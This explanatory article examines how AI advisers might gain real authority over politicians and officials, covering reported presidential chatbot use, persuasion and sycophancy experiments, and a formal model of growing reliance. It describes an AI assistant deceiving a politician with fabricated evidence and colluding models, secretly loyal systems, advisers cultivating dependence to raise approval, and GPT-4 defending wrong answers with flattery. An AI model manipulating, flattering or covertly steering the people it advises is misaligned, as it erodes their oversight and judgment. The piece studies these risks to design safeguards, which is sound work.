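# Organisational safeguards against AI advisers capturing human decision-makers

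## What it means for an AI adviser to capture a decision-maker

Adviser capture occurs when a decision-maker keeps the formal power to decide but in practice decides as an adviser directs. Until recently, the adviser was always a person. Politicians, officials and executives now also ask large language models (AI systems that answer questions and draft text in ordinary language) for facts, summaries, forecasts and recommendations. These systems can change what an organisation does without holding any power of their own. They do so through soft influence, which means changing someone's decisions through advice, framing, selection of information or trust, without force, threats or payment.

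Advice is useful only if it can influence decisions, so every good adviser has some soft influence. This becomes a problem when decision-makers gradually stop judging the advice for themselves. Institutions have long dealt with this problem with human advisers, and some of their safeguards, such as requiring a second signature or regularly transferring officials, may also work for AI. How well they would work depends on the kind of influence the AI has.

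### Two presidents and their chatbots

In December 2025 Donald Trump reportedly spent hours at the White House questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, with Musk present. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026) summarises the account, which comes from a TIME magazine article of 1 October 2026. Trump asked about his presidency, his legacy and how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official in the room, Grok's answer described Maduro as a repressive ruler with very little public support and predicted that his removal would probably please many people in the country. The exchange left Trump with the impression that Grok was "ingenious". In January 2026 US forces captured Maduro, and Venezuelans celebrated in large numbers.

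No evidence has emerged that Grok determined the Venezuela operation, as The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* states. Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026) raises the question but does not settle it. The United States was already blockading Venezuela by sea and had designated Maduro's government a terrorist organisation, so showing that Grok made a difference would require knowing what Trump would have ordered without it.

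Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin of the Judiciary Committee and Robert Garcia of the Oversight Committee, raised the report in a letter to Trump dated 28 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*, they called the technology "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone" and warned about influence from unaccountable third parties. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November and asked that the exchanges be preserved as presidential records. Politico quoted a White House official as saying that the administration preserves all records required by law.

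The South Korean case is better documented because the president published it himself. On 21 October 2026 Lee Jae Myung posted a message on X headed "I asked Gemini", referring to Google's AI assistant. The opposition had criticised him for having the head of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attend a Cabinet meeting, since the agency might one day investigate him or his party. According to The Korea Times' *President Lee to increase engagement through live broadcasts, social media* (2026), Lee cited Gemini's response to support his claim that barring the agency's chief would conflict with his legal authority to supervise the administration.

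Opposition politicians then asked the same tool their own questions and got answers that suited them. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) reports several. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party got an answer warning that attendance could create a perception of compromised independence. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini's answer was that regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, of the same party, accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee replied that he already knew the answer and had cited the tool to show that the criticism contradicted basic facts. His spokesman added that the president had checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern.

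On the published evidence, neither president was a captured decision-maker. Lee had been calling for the agency chiefs' attendance since January, long before the post, and he cited the chatbot to support a decision he had already made. The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* reports that, before taking office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis. That remark is more relevant to capture, because research helps form a decision and a post defending it afterwards cannot.

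Outsiders will usually find it hard to tell whether a leader remains in control or merely endorses a machine's conclusions. When a journalist asked the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson how one could know this about a president, she answered that there is no simple way to monitor for good use (Bryson, 2026, *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*). She trusted the network of people and institutions that hold a leader to account, which matters more the more powerful the leader is.

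### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a distinction that makes capture intelligible, between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions. Law or a job description confers formal authority. Real authority often lies with whoever holds the information. Shareholders have limited control over their board, the top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole observe that a country's president has real control over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

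Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who looks into possible projects and recommends one. The projects look alike at the outset, and for each party at least one of them would turn out badly. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises ever more steeply as she tries to know more. The agent learns it with probability e. If the principal knows, she picks her favourite, which brings her a profit of B. If only the agent knows, he proposes his own favourite, which brings her αB on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. If neither knows, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

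u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − g(E)

The middle term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority, which arise with probability (1 − E)e. The principal could overrule him in all of them. She accepts his proposal, without being deceived or pressured, because she is uninformed and her own choice might be worse.

The formula also gives the value of the principal's own investigation. A small increase in E is worth B(1 − αe) per unit, and she stops investigating once the burden of further effort reaches that value. Suppose α is 0.9. If the agent finds the answer half the time, the return on her effort is 0.55B. If he finds it 95 per cent of the time, the return drops to 0.145B. A better-informed adviser therefore gives a rational principal a reason to investigate less, and as E falls, more of the decisions pass to him.

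Aghion and Tirole treat α, which measures how well the agent's interests match the principal's, as given. Someone who consults an AI system has to estimate it, mostly from answers she could check. If the system advises her well on a hundred routine matters and badly on three where its aims differ from hers, she will overestimate α for those three and have no more reason to investigate them than the rest. Aghion and Tirole modelled human organisations and did not consider AI advisers, but the argument requires only that an adviser's reliability varies with the subject.

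In the model, a subordinate has more real authority when his superior is overloaded, because she cannot learn about every matter under her. Urgency has the same effect. For example, company directors who take no interest in the annual report until they receive the documents usually have to approve it. A superior may also build a reputation for leaving minor matters alone, which increases the subordinate's real authority. More surprisingly, so does having several superiors who must agree unanimously before they intervene. This result bears on any scheme that requires approval by several people.

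Real authority in an adviser can be useful because it encourages the adviser to gather information, a benefit that Aghion and Tirole weigh against the principal's loss of control. Accepting one proposal unread is a convenience, but it becomes capture when the decision-maker routinely accepts proposals unread and no longer chooses which ones to examine. Reliance, the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice, is an imperfect sign of capture, because an official who examines every recommendation and finds each one sound would score as high as one who accepts them all unread.

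### How capture differs from seizure

Much of the writing on how people might lose control to AI concerns force and infrastructure. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to take over a state. Dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI systems replace those people and obey a single leader, that leader no longer needs human supporters. In one of the paper's examples, autonomous military robots pass their security tests and carry out a coup after deployment.

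An infrastructure seizure of this kind takes the machinery of power away from its lawful holders or turns it against them, whereas capture leaves it in their hands. A captured minister still signs orders herself and within her powers, so a security system that checks whether an order came from an authorised person will find that it did. There is no moment of breach at which anyone could raise an alarm. However, the minister can still refuse the next piece of advice, while a government facing armed robots cannot simply refuse to be attacked. The two routes can also combine, since Davidson and colleagues count persuasion and strategic planning among the capabilities officials might use to build up power before a coup.

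Capture also fits into a wider process. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through small steps, without a sudden takeover or a coordinated bid for power by AI systems. They reason that these institutions serve human interests partly because people vote and spend, and partly because the institutions need human labour and thought to run. When AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. In their account, competition drives the change, because firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind and eventually give way to those that delegate. The argument is theoretical and concerns whole societies, but it also gives a motive for reliance within a single organisation that does not depend on manipulation, since an official who insists on reading everything herself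 is slower than a colleague who does not.

### Four routes to real authority

An AI assistant that summarises documents and sorts an inbox determines what its user sees. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent chooses which of his findings to pass on, and the principal decides based on those. A summary can steer its reader towards one conclusion even if every sentence in it is true. The assistant may reduce a critic's memorandum to two uncharitable lines, or never show it to the leader.

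An adviser can also steer a decision by controlling which options the decision-maker considers. A principal who knows nothing about the available projects would not pick one by herself, so in effect she chooses between the agent's proposal and doing nothing. A leader who asks an AI system for three courses of action is similarly unlikely to choose a fourth that the system leaves out. The Korean quarrel was a milder case, in which the users framed the question. Politicians who asked about legal authority came away with the opposite conclusion from those who asked about investigative independence, and each conclusion seemed to settle the matter.

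Trust grows when advice turns out to be right. Grok's forecast about Venezuela is a weak example, since predicting that many people would welcome the fall of an unpopular ruler took no great insight. A correct forecast of the public's reaction also does not show that an operation was wise. Yet a leader who remembers the success may scrutinise the adviser's advice less on very different questions. An adviser that waits until it is trusted before trying to influence her may need little rhetorical skill. Experimenters have begun to measure how strongly AI advice influences people.

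The fourth route is through other people. Leaders check what one source tells them against aides, outside experts and the public. If the aides and experts use the same AI system to write their briefings and reports, they may appear to confirm each other while repeating one source.

In early 2026, AI safety researchers debated a scenario that combines the four routes. A politician's AI assistant falsely claims, in its usual helpful tone, that a longtime aide is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, other evidence seems to support the claim. Her chief of staff mentions that the aide has hardly been at work and leaves much of his job to his own AI. A think-tank report, fabricated by AI, contains graphs of his bad foreign-policy advice. Emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic, demand action on the issue he had told her to ignore. When she asks the assistant for evidence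 in the aide's favour, it gives her the weakest counterarguments available. She also remembers dismissing the assistant's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs and her approval rating collapsed.

The scenario makes the strong assumption that AI systems outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and speed up AI research a hundredfold. It also assumes that one or more of these systems is trying to implant particular falsehoods, that different models may collude, and that nobody has taken precautions. No reported case resembles it. Even under these assumptions, the claim is only that such a system could get most people to do something slightly outside the range of normal opinion.

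### Persuasion or deference?

A critic of the scenario replied that governments already live with biased experts. Technical advisers exaggerate the threats they study and bring political leanings to their work. Politicians trust them too much or too little, which causes trouble, but democracies have survived it. The critic expected AI advisers to pose a problem of about the same size, unless issues became too complicated for leaders to follow even with the help of opposing advisers, and the simple default choices also became catastrophic. Leaders would then have to defer to AI advisers on a massive scale, and the trouble would come from the systems' competence rather than from persuasion.

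The author answered that human advisers have been tolerable for reasons that may not last. One adviser could seldom influence many decision-makers at once. Leaders also did most of the important thinking themselves. They asked whether a claim was true and what the adviser stood to gain, and they argued with people who disagreed. An AI system would act as both executive assistant and trusted counsellor. Much of the leader's information would reach her through it, and it would take over parts of that thinking. The author had no particular guess when asked what catastrophe an AI adviser could cause that a human one could not, but suggested that many small decisions might add up to one.

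That last answer is the weakest part of the case because it gives a sceptic little to test. The two nearly agreed on the main point. The author conceded that the system might not need to be very persuasive if it had enough trust and control over information, and the critic granted that people would probably be strongly tempted to defer to systems as capable as those assumed. The 1997 model supports the critic's description. Its principal gives up real authority to an agent without being persuaded of anything, simply because he knows more and she has other things to do. If that is right, training officials to spot manipulation will protect them less than maintaining their ability to find things out for themselves.

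### Where bad advice comes from

An adviser that steers its user wrongly may have aims of its own, may secretly serve someone else, or may be mistaken or eager to please. The advice can read the same in all these cases, even though they need different remedies.

A system with its own aims is the hardest to guard against, because it could give sound advice nearly all the time and distort only the few answers that affect those aims. It might also adapt to any checks it had information about. This behaviour remains hypothetical in an advisory role, and the scenario of the politician and her aide illustrates it but is not evidence for it.

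An AI system with a secret loyalty covertly advances one actor's interests while appearing to serve its users and the law. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy, except that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. They consider the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. A company head could instruct AI workers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal without any other person knowing. They recommend that AI projects audit systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical purposes from several independent providers. Advice can also come to serve outsiders without the developer's knowledge. In Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicts that any AI system that advises a government "will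 be hacked", and says that Russia already manipulates training data. Raskin and Garcia raised the same concern about third parties, citing Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, which they attributed to adjustments by Musk.

Error and flattery need no hidden purpose, and they have the most evidence of the three. Raskin and Garcia cited a reported case in which US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report misidentified it. In their words, quoted in FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the mistake "could have easily precipitated a war with China". Flattery, unlike error, pushes leaders towards what they already think. An adviser that always agrees with a leader doesn't change her mind, but she may come to rely on it as heavily as on one that does, and a later version of the system could exploit that reliance.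 Schneier says overconfident and obsequious answers result from corporate decisions and are not inherent in the technology. Bryson expects the confident tone, at least, to persist as long as most of the training text is fluent and confident. If Schneier is right, a government can ask its supplier for a better adviser, but on Bryson's view it has to teach its staff to discount the tone.

### Six safeguards and four questions

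Six safeguards could help an organisation take advice from AI without handing over its decisions. Several adapt older arrangements for human staff, and most have not been tested against a capable AI adviser that captures decision-makers gradually.

- Limits on AI roles in governance restrict the matters on which a system may advise or act.
- Separation of duties divides a task so that no single person or system can both start and complete it.
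- Under multi-party approval, a decision takes effect only when two or more authorised people consent.
- Rotation replaces overseers on a fixed schedule so that no relationship with the adviser lasts long. A memory reset does something similar from the other side, by deleting what the system has stored about its users.
- A second opinion is advice on the same question from another source, here another AI system. It is independent if that system has not seen the first advice, and adversarial if its task is to attack it.
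- An insider-threat programme is an organisation's standing arrangement to prevent, detect and respond to harm by those with authorised access.

Many controls look for a forbidden act, such as an unauthorised payment or a login at three in the morning, so they may miss capture when every step looks reasonable. The politician in the scenario does nothing forbidden. She reads a report, listens to her chief of staff and dismisses an aide, and a reviewer who examined each step separately would probably pass them all.

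A safeguard against capture may fail if it relies on people whose judgement the adviser has shaped. For example, a rule that three officials must agree offers little protection if one system has briefed all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they share a dependency. An organisation can investigate how large the shared dependency is, for instance by finding out which tools its approvers use to prepare.

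A related but separate question is whether the safeguard preserves information that the adviser does not control. An official may think independently and still have only the system's summaries to judge by. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E stays above zero only while the principal has some way of learning what the projects are worth. An organisation that has dismissed its analysts or stopped collecting its own figures will find it expensive to restore that capacity.

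Most safeguards aim at prevention, but slow influence may be well advanced before anyone suspects it, so it also matters whether a safeguard can reverse a shift that has already taken place. Switching off the politician's AI assistant would stop further bad advice, but it would not bring back the aide, who has left, or restore her habit of asking him. Her remaining staff would still hold the opinions they formed while working with the system.

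## How strongly AI advice moves people, and how reliance builds up

An AI adviser's gradual influence depends on how far one piece of advice shifts a decision, and on whether following it makes a person more willing to follow the next. Researchers have measured the shift in large experiments, mostly with members of the public who talked to an AI system for a few minutes. They know much less about how reliance grows over months. A few studies have followed people for days or weeks. For longer periods there is only a mathematical model, which makes precise predictions but is not based on data.

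### Persuasion in a single conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against people who persuade competitively or professionally, in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or a machine. They compared each shift with that of a control group who chatted with an AI system about something non-political. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did.

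| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and earned more if they persuaded more. Forty-three came back for another experiment after eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but gained only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

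The debaters had typically taken 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. The unrestricted AI had made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Humans and AI systems that made more claims were more persuasive. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

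In this experiment, much of AI's advantage came from length and speed, which an organisation can control, so it could set limits on both for its advisers. However, the researchers restricted the two together, so their experiment cannot show which one mattered.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested members of the public in single text chats, not officials taking advice over months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nothing depended on their answers. Expertise may give officials some protection, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But an official may consult the same adviser hundreds of times and come to trust it.

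The effects of a single conversation largely faded within months. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their chats. AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. An adviser used daily could renew its influence before the earlier effect faded, but whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect is not yet known.

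### When the adviser favours one answer

Opinions on policy rarely have a correct answer, so shifting them does not show that anyone decided worse. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested a choice that has a correct answer. Participants in their experiment put a fixed sum into an index fund in each of six periods and had to choose between two providers. One charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller cut at the end. Both funds tracked the same index, so for any given sum one of them paid more whatever the market did, but participants had to do some arithmetic to work out which.

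Unknown to the investors, a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini was instructed to promote one of the funds, picked at random. Without advice, 64 per cent of investors chose the better fund. That share rose to 87 per cent when the chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34 per cent when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers, who earned a commission if they succeeded, had less influence: 80 per cent of investors chose the better fund when the advisers promoted it, and 49 per cent did when they promoted the worse one. People who reported working as financial advisers had more influence than human advisers overall, but less than the chatbot.

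Some investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant, acting as the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose, but not which fund would earn it. Despite this disclosure, they followed the chatbot as closely as the others did. Of those told, 90 per cent chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 35 per cent chose it when the chatbot promoted the other. A warning that an adviser has an interest may therefore be of little use unless it also identifies the choice that benefits the adviser.

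When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99 per cent of 1,000 trials. An organisation that tested the model this way before buying it would have judged it reliable, without learning anything about how it behaved under a supplier's hidden instructions.

Officials who doubt advice from an AI system may ask it to justify that advice. In a study described in Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Kate Kellogg of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her colleagues logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When a consultant questioned its answer, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support the same conclusion. Further challenges brought apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, then a wider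 mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. GPT-4 kept defending its suggestions even when they were wrong.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently to a challenge. Walsh also gives no figure for how many consultants gave in. Even so, the study points to a weakness in the common practice of checking advice by questioning the adviser, because the user then has to judge the adviser's replies too. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticise the output.

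### Flattery and useful information

Everyday AI assistants are seldom instructed to promote a particular answer, but they tend to agree with their users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether this makes people's first thoughts harder to shift. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a pool of thirty, such as how much to invest in shares, how much to give a stranger or how much tax someone owed. They first stated which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for two and a half to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more supportive.

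The ordinary chatbot raised 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from their initial leanings. Those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without a chat. In tasks with a correct answer, it also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more supportive chatbot brought people together less, but it did not detectably drive them apart. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people further towards their first leanings.

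Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the chatbot's useful information generally outweighed its flattery. For ordinary assistants, this weakens the fear that flattery must trap leaders in their own opinions. It is less reassuring about capture, because people who abandon their first leaning after taking advice are still following the adviser. In this experiment they mostly benefited, as the Bayreuth investors did when the chatbot promoted the better fund. A few minutes of advice can clearly change a decision, but whether the change is for the better depends heavily on what the system is set up to recommend, which the user usually cannot see.

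### Days and weeks of advice

Finding out whether reliance grows requires following the same people over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Participants reported taking slightly more of its advice with each session, by about 0.08 standard deviations. They also felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent. But the study had no comparison group without AI, so some of the rise may come from participants getting used to the study.

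A longer trial gives weaker evidence that reliance grows. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed a personal matter every other day with a chatbot that was affirming, neutral or challenging, while a control group used no AI. People felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, but no other measure taken after each session rose over time, including their intention to act on its advice. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the affirming one made people more inclined to seek its advice relative to that of friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, but this difference appeared early.

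Resetting a chatbot's memory may leave much of people's reliance on it intact, because people evidently grow attached even to an adviser that does not remember them. In the three-week trial, the chatbots kept no record of earlier conversations, yet people still felt increasingly understood. In the five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that received summaries of their previous chats. Those participants' reported use of its advice rose no faster than that of participants whose chatbot started afresh each day.

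Reliance on AI may also affect how people treat human advisers. After five days, participants who used either the chatbot with summaries or the one without personal information were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If officials reacted the same way, they would less often consult the people who might correct the AI.

The talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) described a month-long trial of 3,500 people, led by Hannah Kirk, in which participants wanted more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Companionship differs from professional advice, but the finding suggests that an organisation should not use staff satisfaction to judge dependence, because people may turn to an assistant more while reporting that they like it less.

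These trials relied largely on what people said about personal advice. None measured the share of an official's decisions that followed the advice, which is what reliance means here. The results make it plausible that reliance grows gradually, but they can't be used to estimate how fast.

### A model of growing reliance

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) treats reliance as something the adviser's own messages can change. The paper responds to boxing, an old idea in AI safety which holds that a system is safe if it can only answer questions, because people can always ignore it. Oberman argues that being free to ignore one answer does not make a long relationship safe. For example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, she follows it turn by turn and could not work out the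 route alone.

The model proceeds in rounds, with one message from the adviser in each. The state of affairs in round t is x(t), the message is m(t), and reliance is ε(t). The next state follows a mixture:

x(t+1) ~ (1 − ε(t)) · T₀(x(t)) + ε(t) · D(x(t), m(t))

Here T₀ gives the probability of each outcome if the person acts as she had planned, and D gives it if she does what the adviser's message directs. If ε is 0.3, she follows the adviser in three rounds out of ten on average and her own plan in the other seven. At ε = 0 the adviser has no effect, and at ε = 1 she always follows it.

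Reliance then changes according to a second equation:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

The number η measures how strongly a message builds reliance. Engaging or flattering messages have a high η, and a plain answer may have an η of zero. The factor 1 − ε(t) is the room left for growth, so the same message adds less when the person already relies heavily on the adviser. The number δ is the rate at which reliance fades. If η stays constant, reliance approaches a ceiling of η/(η + δ), where growth and fading balance. Starting from zero, it follows

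ε(t) = η/(η + δ) · [1 − (1 − η − δ)^t]

No study has measured η or δ for a real adviser, so the values here are invented. If η is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the ceiling is 0.83 and reliance grows as follows.

| Rounds completed | Reliance | Increase in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.024 |
| 26 | 0.67 | 0.010 |
| 52 | 0.80 | 0.002 |

If each round lasts a week, the person follows the adviser in 44 per cent of her decisions after three months and in 80 per cent after a year. No week adds more than five percentage points, so she and her colleagues might not notice the change. Reliance also fades much more slowly than it grows. If the adviser stopped cultivating it after a year, it would take about 60 weeks to fall from 80 per cent back to 44 per cent. A change of overseer could interrupt the build-up of reliance.

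The shape of the curve depends on the invented numbers. If η were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the ceiling would be 0.50 and reliance after 52 rounds would be 0.33. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how opinions faded, but their results can't be used to set δ, because someone may forget an argument about one policy and remain just as ready to accept the adviser's next one.

Assuming that reliance starts at zero may also be too optimistic. Applying the mixture equation to the Bayreuth experiment gives a rough estimate of reliance at a first meeting. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, it moved about 65 per cent of the investors who would have chosen the worse one alone. When it promoted the worse fund, it moved about 46 per cent of those who would have chosen the better one alone. Reliance was therefore far above zero in both groups, presumably because the choice was hard and unfamiliar.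 The difference suggests that people who can work out an answer for themselves are only somewhat harder to mislead.

### What the person loses

Oberman measures a person's power by what she can still guarantee herself if every message from the adviser is the worst possible for her. In the paper's simplest example, she chooses each round between a demanding task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Alone, she would always take the demanding task. If the adviser recommends the easy one and her reliance is ε, she can expect only 1 − ε per round.

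An adviser that always recommends the demanding task does her no harm, and she receives 1 in every round. But her guarantee is still 1 − ε, because she would follow the adviser just as often if its recommendations changed. An organisation may therefore be losing control while its results remain excellent. In the model, good advice offsets her loss of power, so a helpful adviser does not automatically count as harmful.

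A little reliance can lead to large losses when decisions have lasting consequences. Oberman proves that reliance of ε reduces the value a person can guarantee by at most ε/(1 − γ)², where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each round relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, the most she could obtain over all rounds is 10, and reliance of 0.05 could reduce what she can guarantee by up to 5. The limit is this high because one bad decision can worsen her position in every later round, though the actual loss may be smaller.

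### When cultivating reliance pays

An adviser may gain from building reliance without wanting power or having any hidden loyalty. In Oberman's model, the adviser maximises its user's approval. A plain answer gets the highest immediate approval, while a message that cultivates reliance is slightly less useful and gets c less. But users who already rely on the adviser second-guess it less, so their approval of the same answer rises by α for each unit of reliance. Cultivating reliance therefore lowers approval in the current round and raises it in every later one.

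At zero reliance, a cultivating message adds η to reliance. This brings in αη in the next round and a little less in each round after that, as reliance fades and γ discounts the future. Adding up these returns and comparing them with c shows that cultivation pays if

γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

An adviser optimised mainly for immediate approval would therefore give plain answers, while one optimised for approval over a long relationship would start by cultivating reliance. As reliance rises, each further message increases it less, until the future approval gained no longer makes up for the immediate approval lost. If reliance does not fade, the adviser's best policy is to cultivate it in every round up to that point and give plain answers from then on.

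In Oberman's numerical example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0. Cultivating reliance is then worthwhile for the adviser if γ exceeds about 0.909. If γ is 0.95 and the relationship never ends, the adviser cultivates reliance for 64 rounds and stops once it reaches about 0.47.

Suppose instead that reliance returns to zero after a fixed number of rounds. In a 15-round session, a cultivating message in the first round lowers the adviser's immediate reward by 0.1 and adds a discounted 0.097 over the remaining 14 rounds, so the adviser does better not to cultivate. A sixteenth round raises the later gain to 0.102, which makes cultivation worthwhile. The adviser's best policy changes although the system and its reward are the same, which is why Oberman argues that safety tests should consider the length of the relationship as well as the model. The harm in a 16-round session is tiny, however,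 because only the first message is worth using for cultivation, and it raises reliance to just 0.01.

The 15-round limit is also sensitive to its assumptions. If η were 0.05, as in the growth curve above, the limit would fall to three rounds, beyond which the adviser would gain from cultivation. If the adviser gave up nothing by cultivating, no limit would work, because it would have a reason to cultivate in even the shortest session.

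Evidence is mixed on whether flattery lowers users' approval. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants considered the more supportive chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that heavy flattery does lower it. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the affirming one. Flattery is only one way to build reliance, but if users like it, short sessions will not remove the incentive to flatter them.

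### What caps and resets achieve

An organisation might test an adviser before introducing it and find that staff follow little of its advice. Oberman shows that such a test cannot limit later losses, because the adviser's messages can lead staff to follow more of its advice over time. Checking each message for harmful directions does not solve the problem either, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway.

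A cap on influence keeps ε below a fixed level throughout the relationship, whatever the adviser does and even if its aims are hostile. This limits how much of her guarantee the person can lose. On the growth curve above, a cap of 0.2 would take effect in the fifth round. But when the cap replaces ε in the general limit, that limit is useful only if the cap is smaller than 1 − γ, which is 0.05 when γ is 0.95. The adviser also still has an incentive to build reliance up to the cap.

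Oberman assumes that the adviser does not influence the cap, which is hard to ensure because the people who enforce the cap may use the adviser themselves. They would also need a way to tell unthinking acceptance from considered agreement.

Regular resets return reliance to a low level. If they are frequent enough, cultivating reliance no longer gains an adviser more approval than it loses, so an adviser that maximises approval has no reason to attempt it. Resets do not limit reliance in the time between them, though, so a very effective adviser, or one that users trust from the outset, could still gain a lot of influence before the next reset. An adviser with its own aims might also cultivate reliance even if this lowered its approval.

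In the model, a reset acts on the person's reliance. In practice, a memory reset deletes what the AI system has stored, and the trials by Akbulut and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the two are different. An official who returns to an adviser with no memory of her still remembers it and still has the habit of accepting its recommendations. The model's results for resets apply only to the extent that an organisation can change that habit.

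Oberman separates a person's loss into the control she lacks because she relies on the adviser and the damage already done to her situation. A cap limits the loss of control and a reset can reverse it, but neither undoes the damage. Suppose an adviser persuades a minister to close her department's statistics office. If her reliance then falls to zero, she will judge the next proposal for herself, but without the statistics she needs to judge it well.

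Even a strict cap can allow such damage to build up. In one of the paper's examples, an adviser always steers towards a bad state from which there is no return. If a cap holds reliance at 0.05, the chance of avoiding that state for t rounds is 0.95^t, which is 95 per cent for one round but about 7 per cent for 52. Resets also fail in this example, because reliance grows a little between resets and each interval brings another chance of falling into the bad state. Real advisers are unlikely to steer so consistently towards harm, and many decisions can be reversed. But the example explains why Oberman wants safeguards from the start, and it suggests that irreversible decisions need separate protection.

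### What the model leaves out

In Oberman's model, a person either follows the adviser's direction or ignores it. The model leaves out a third response, using advice to make one's own plans, although careful officials probably often do this. For example, a driver who receives an unexpected direction may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose another route. An official who uses advice in this way may benefit from it without following it, or may reach the adviser's preferred conclusion by reasoning from the facts the adviser selected.

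The model also leaves out changes in the person's goals, measuring every outcome against the ones she had at the beginning. Over several years, an adviser might lead a minister to care less about privacy and more about efficiency. She would then choose the efficient option without any prompting, and a low ε would suggest that she was deciding independently.

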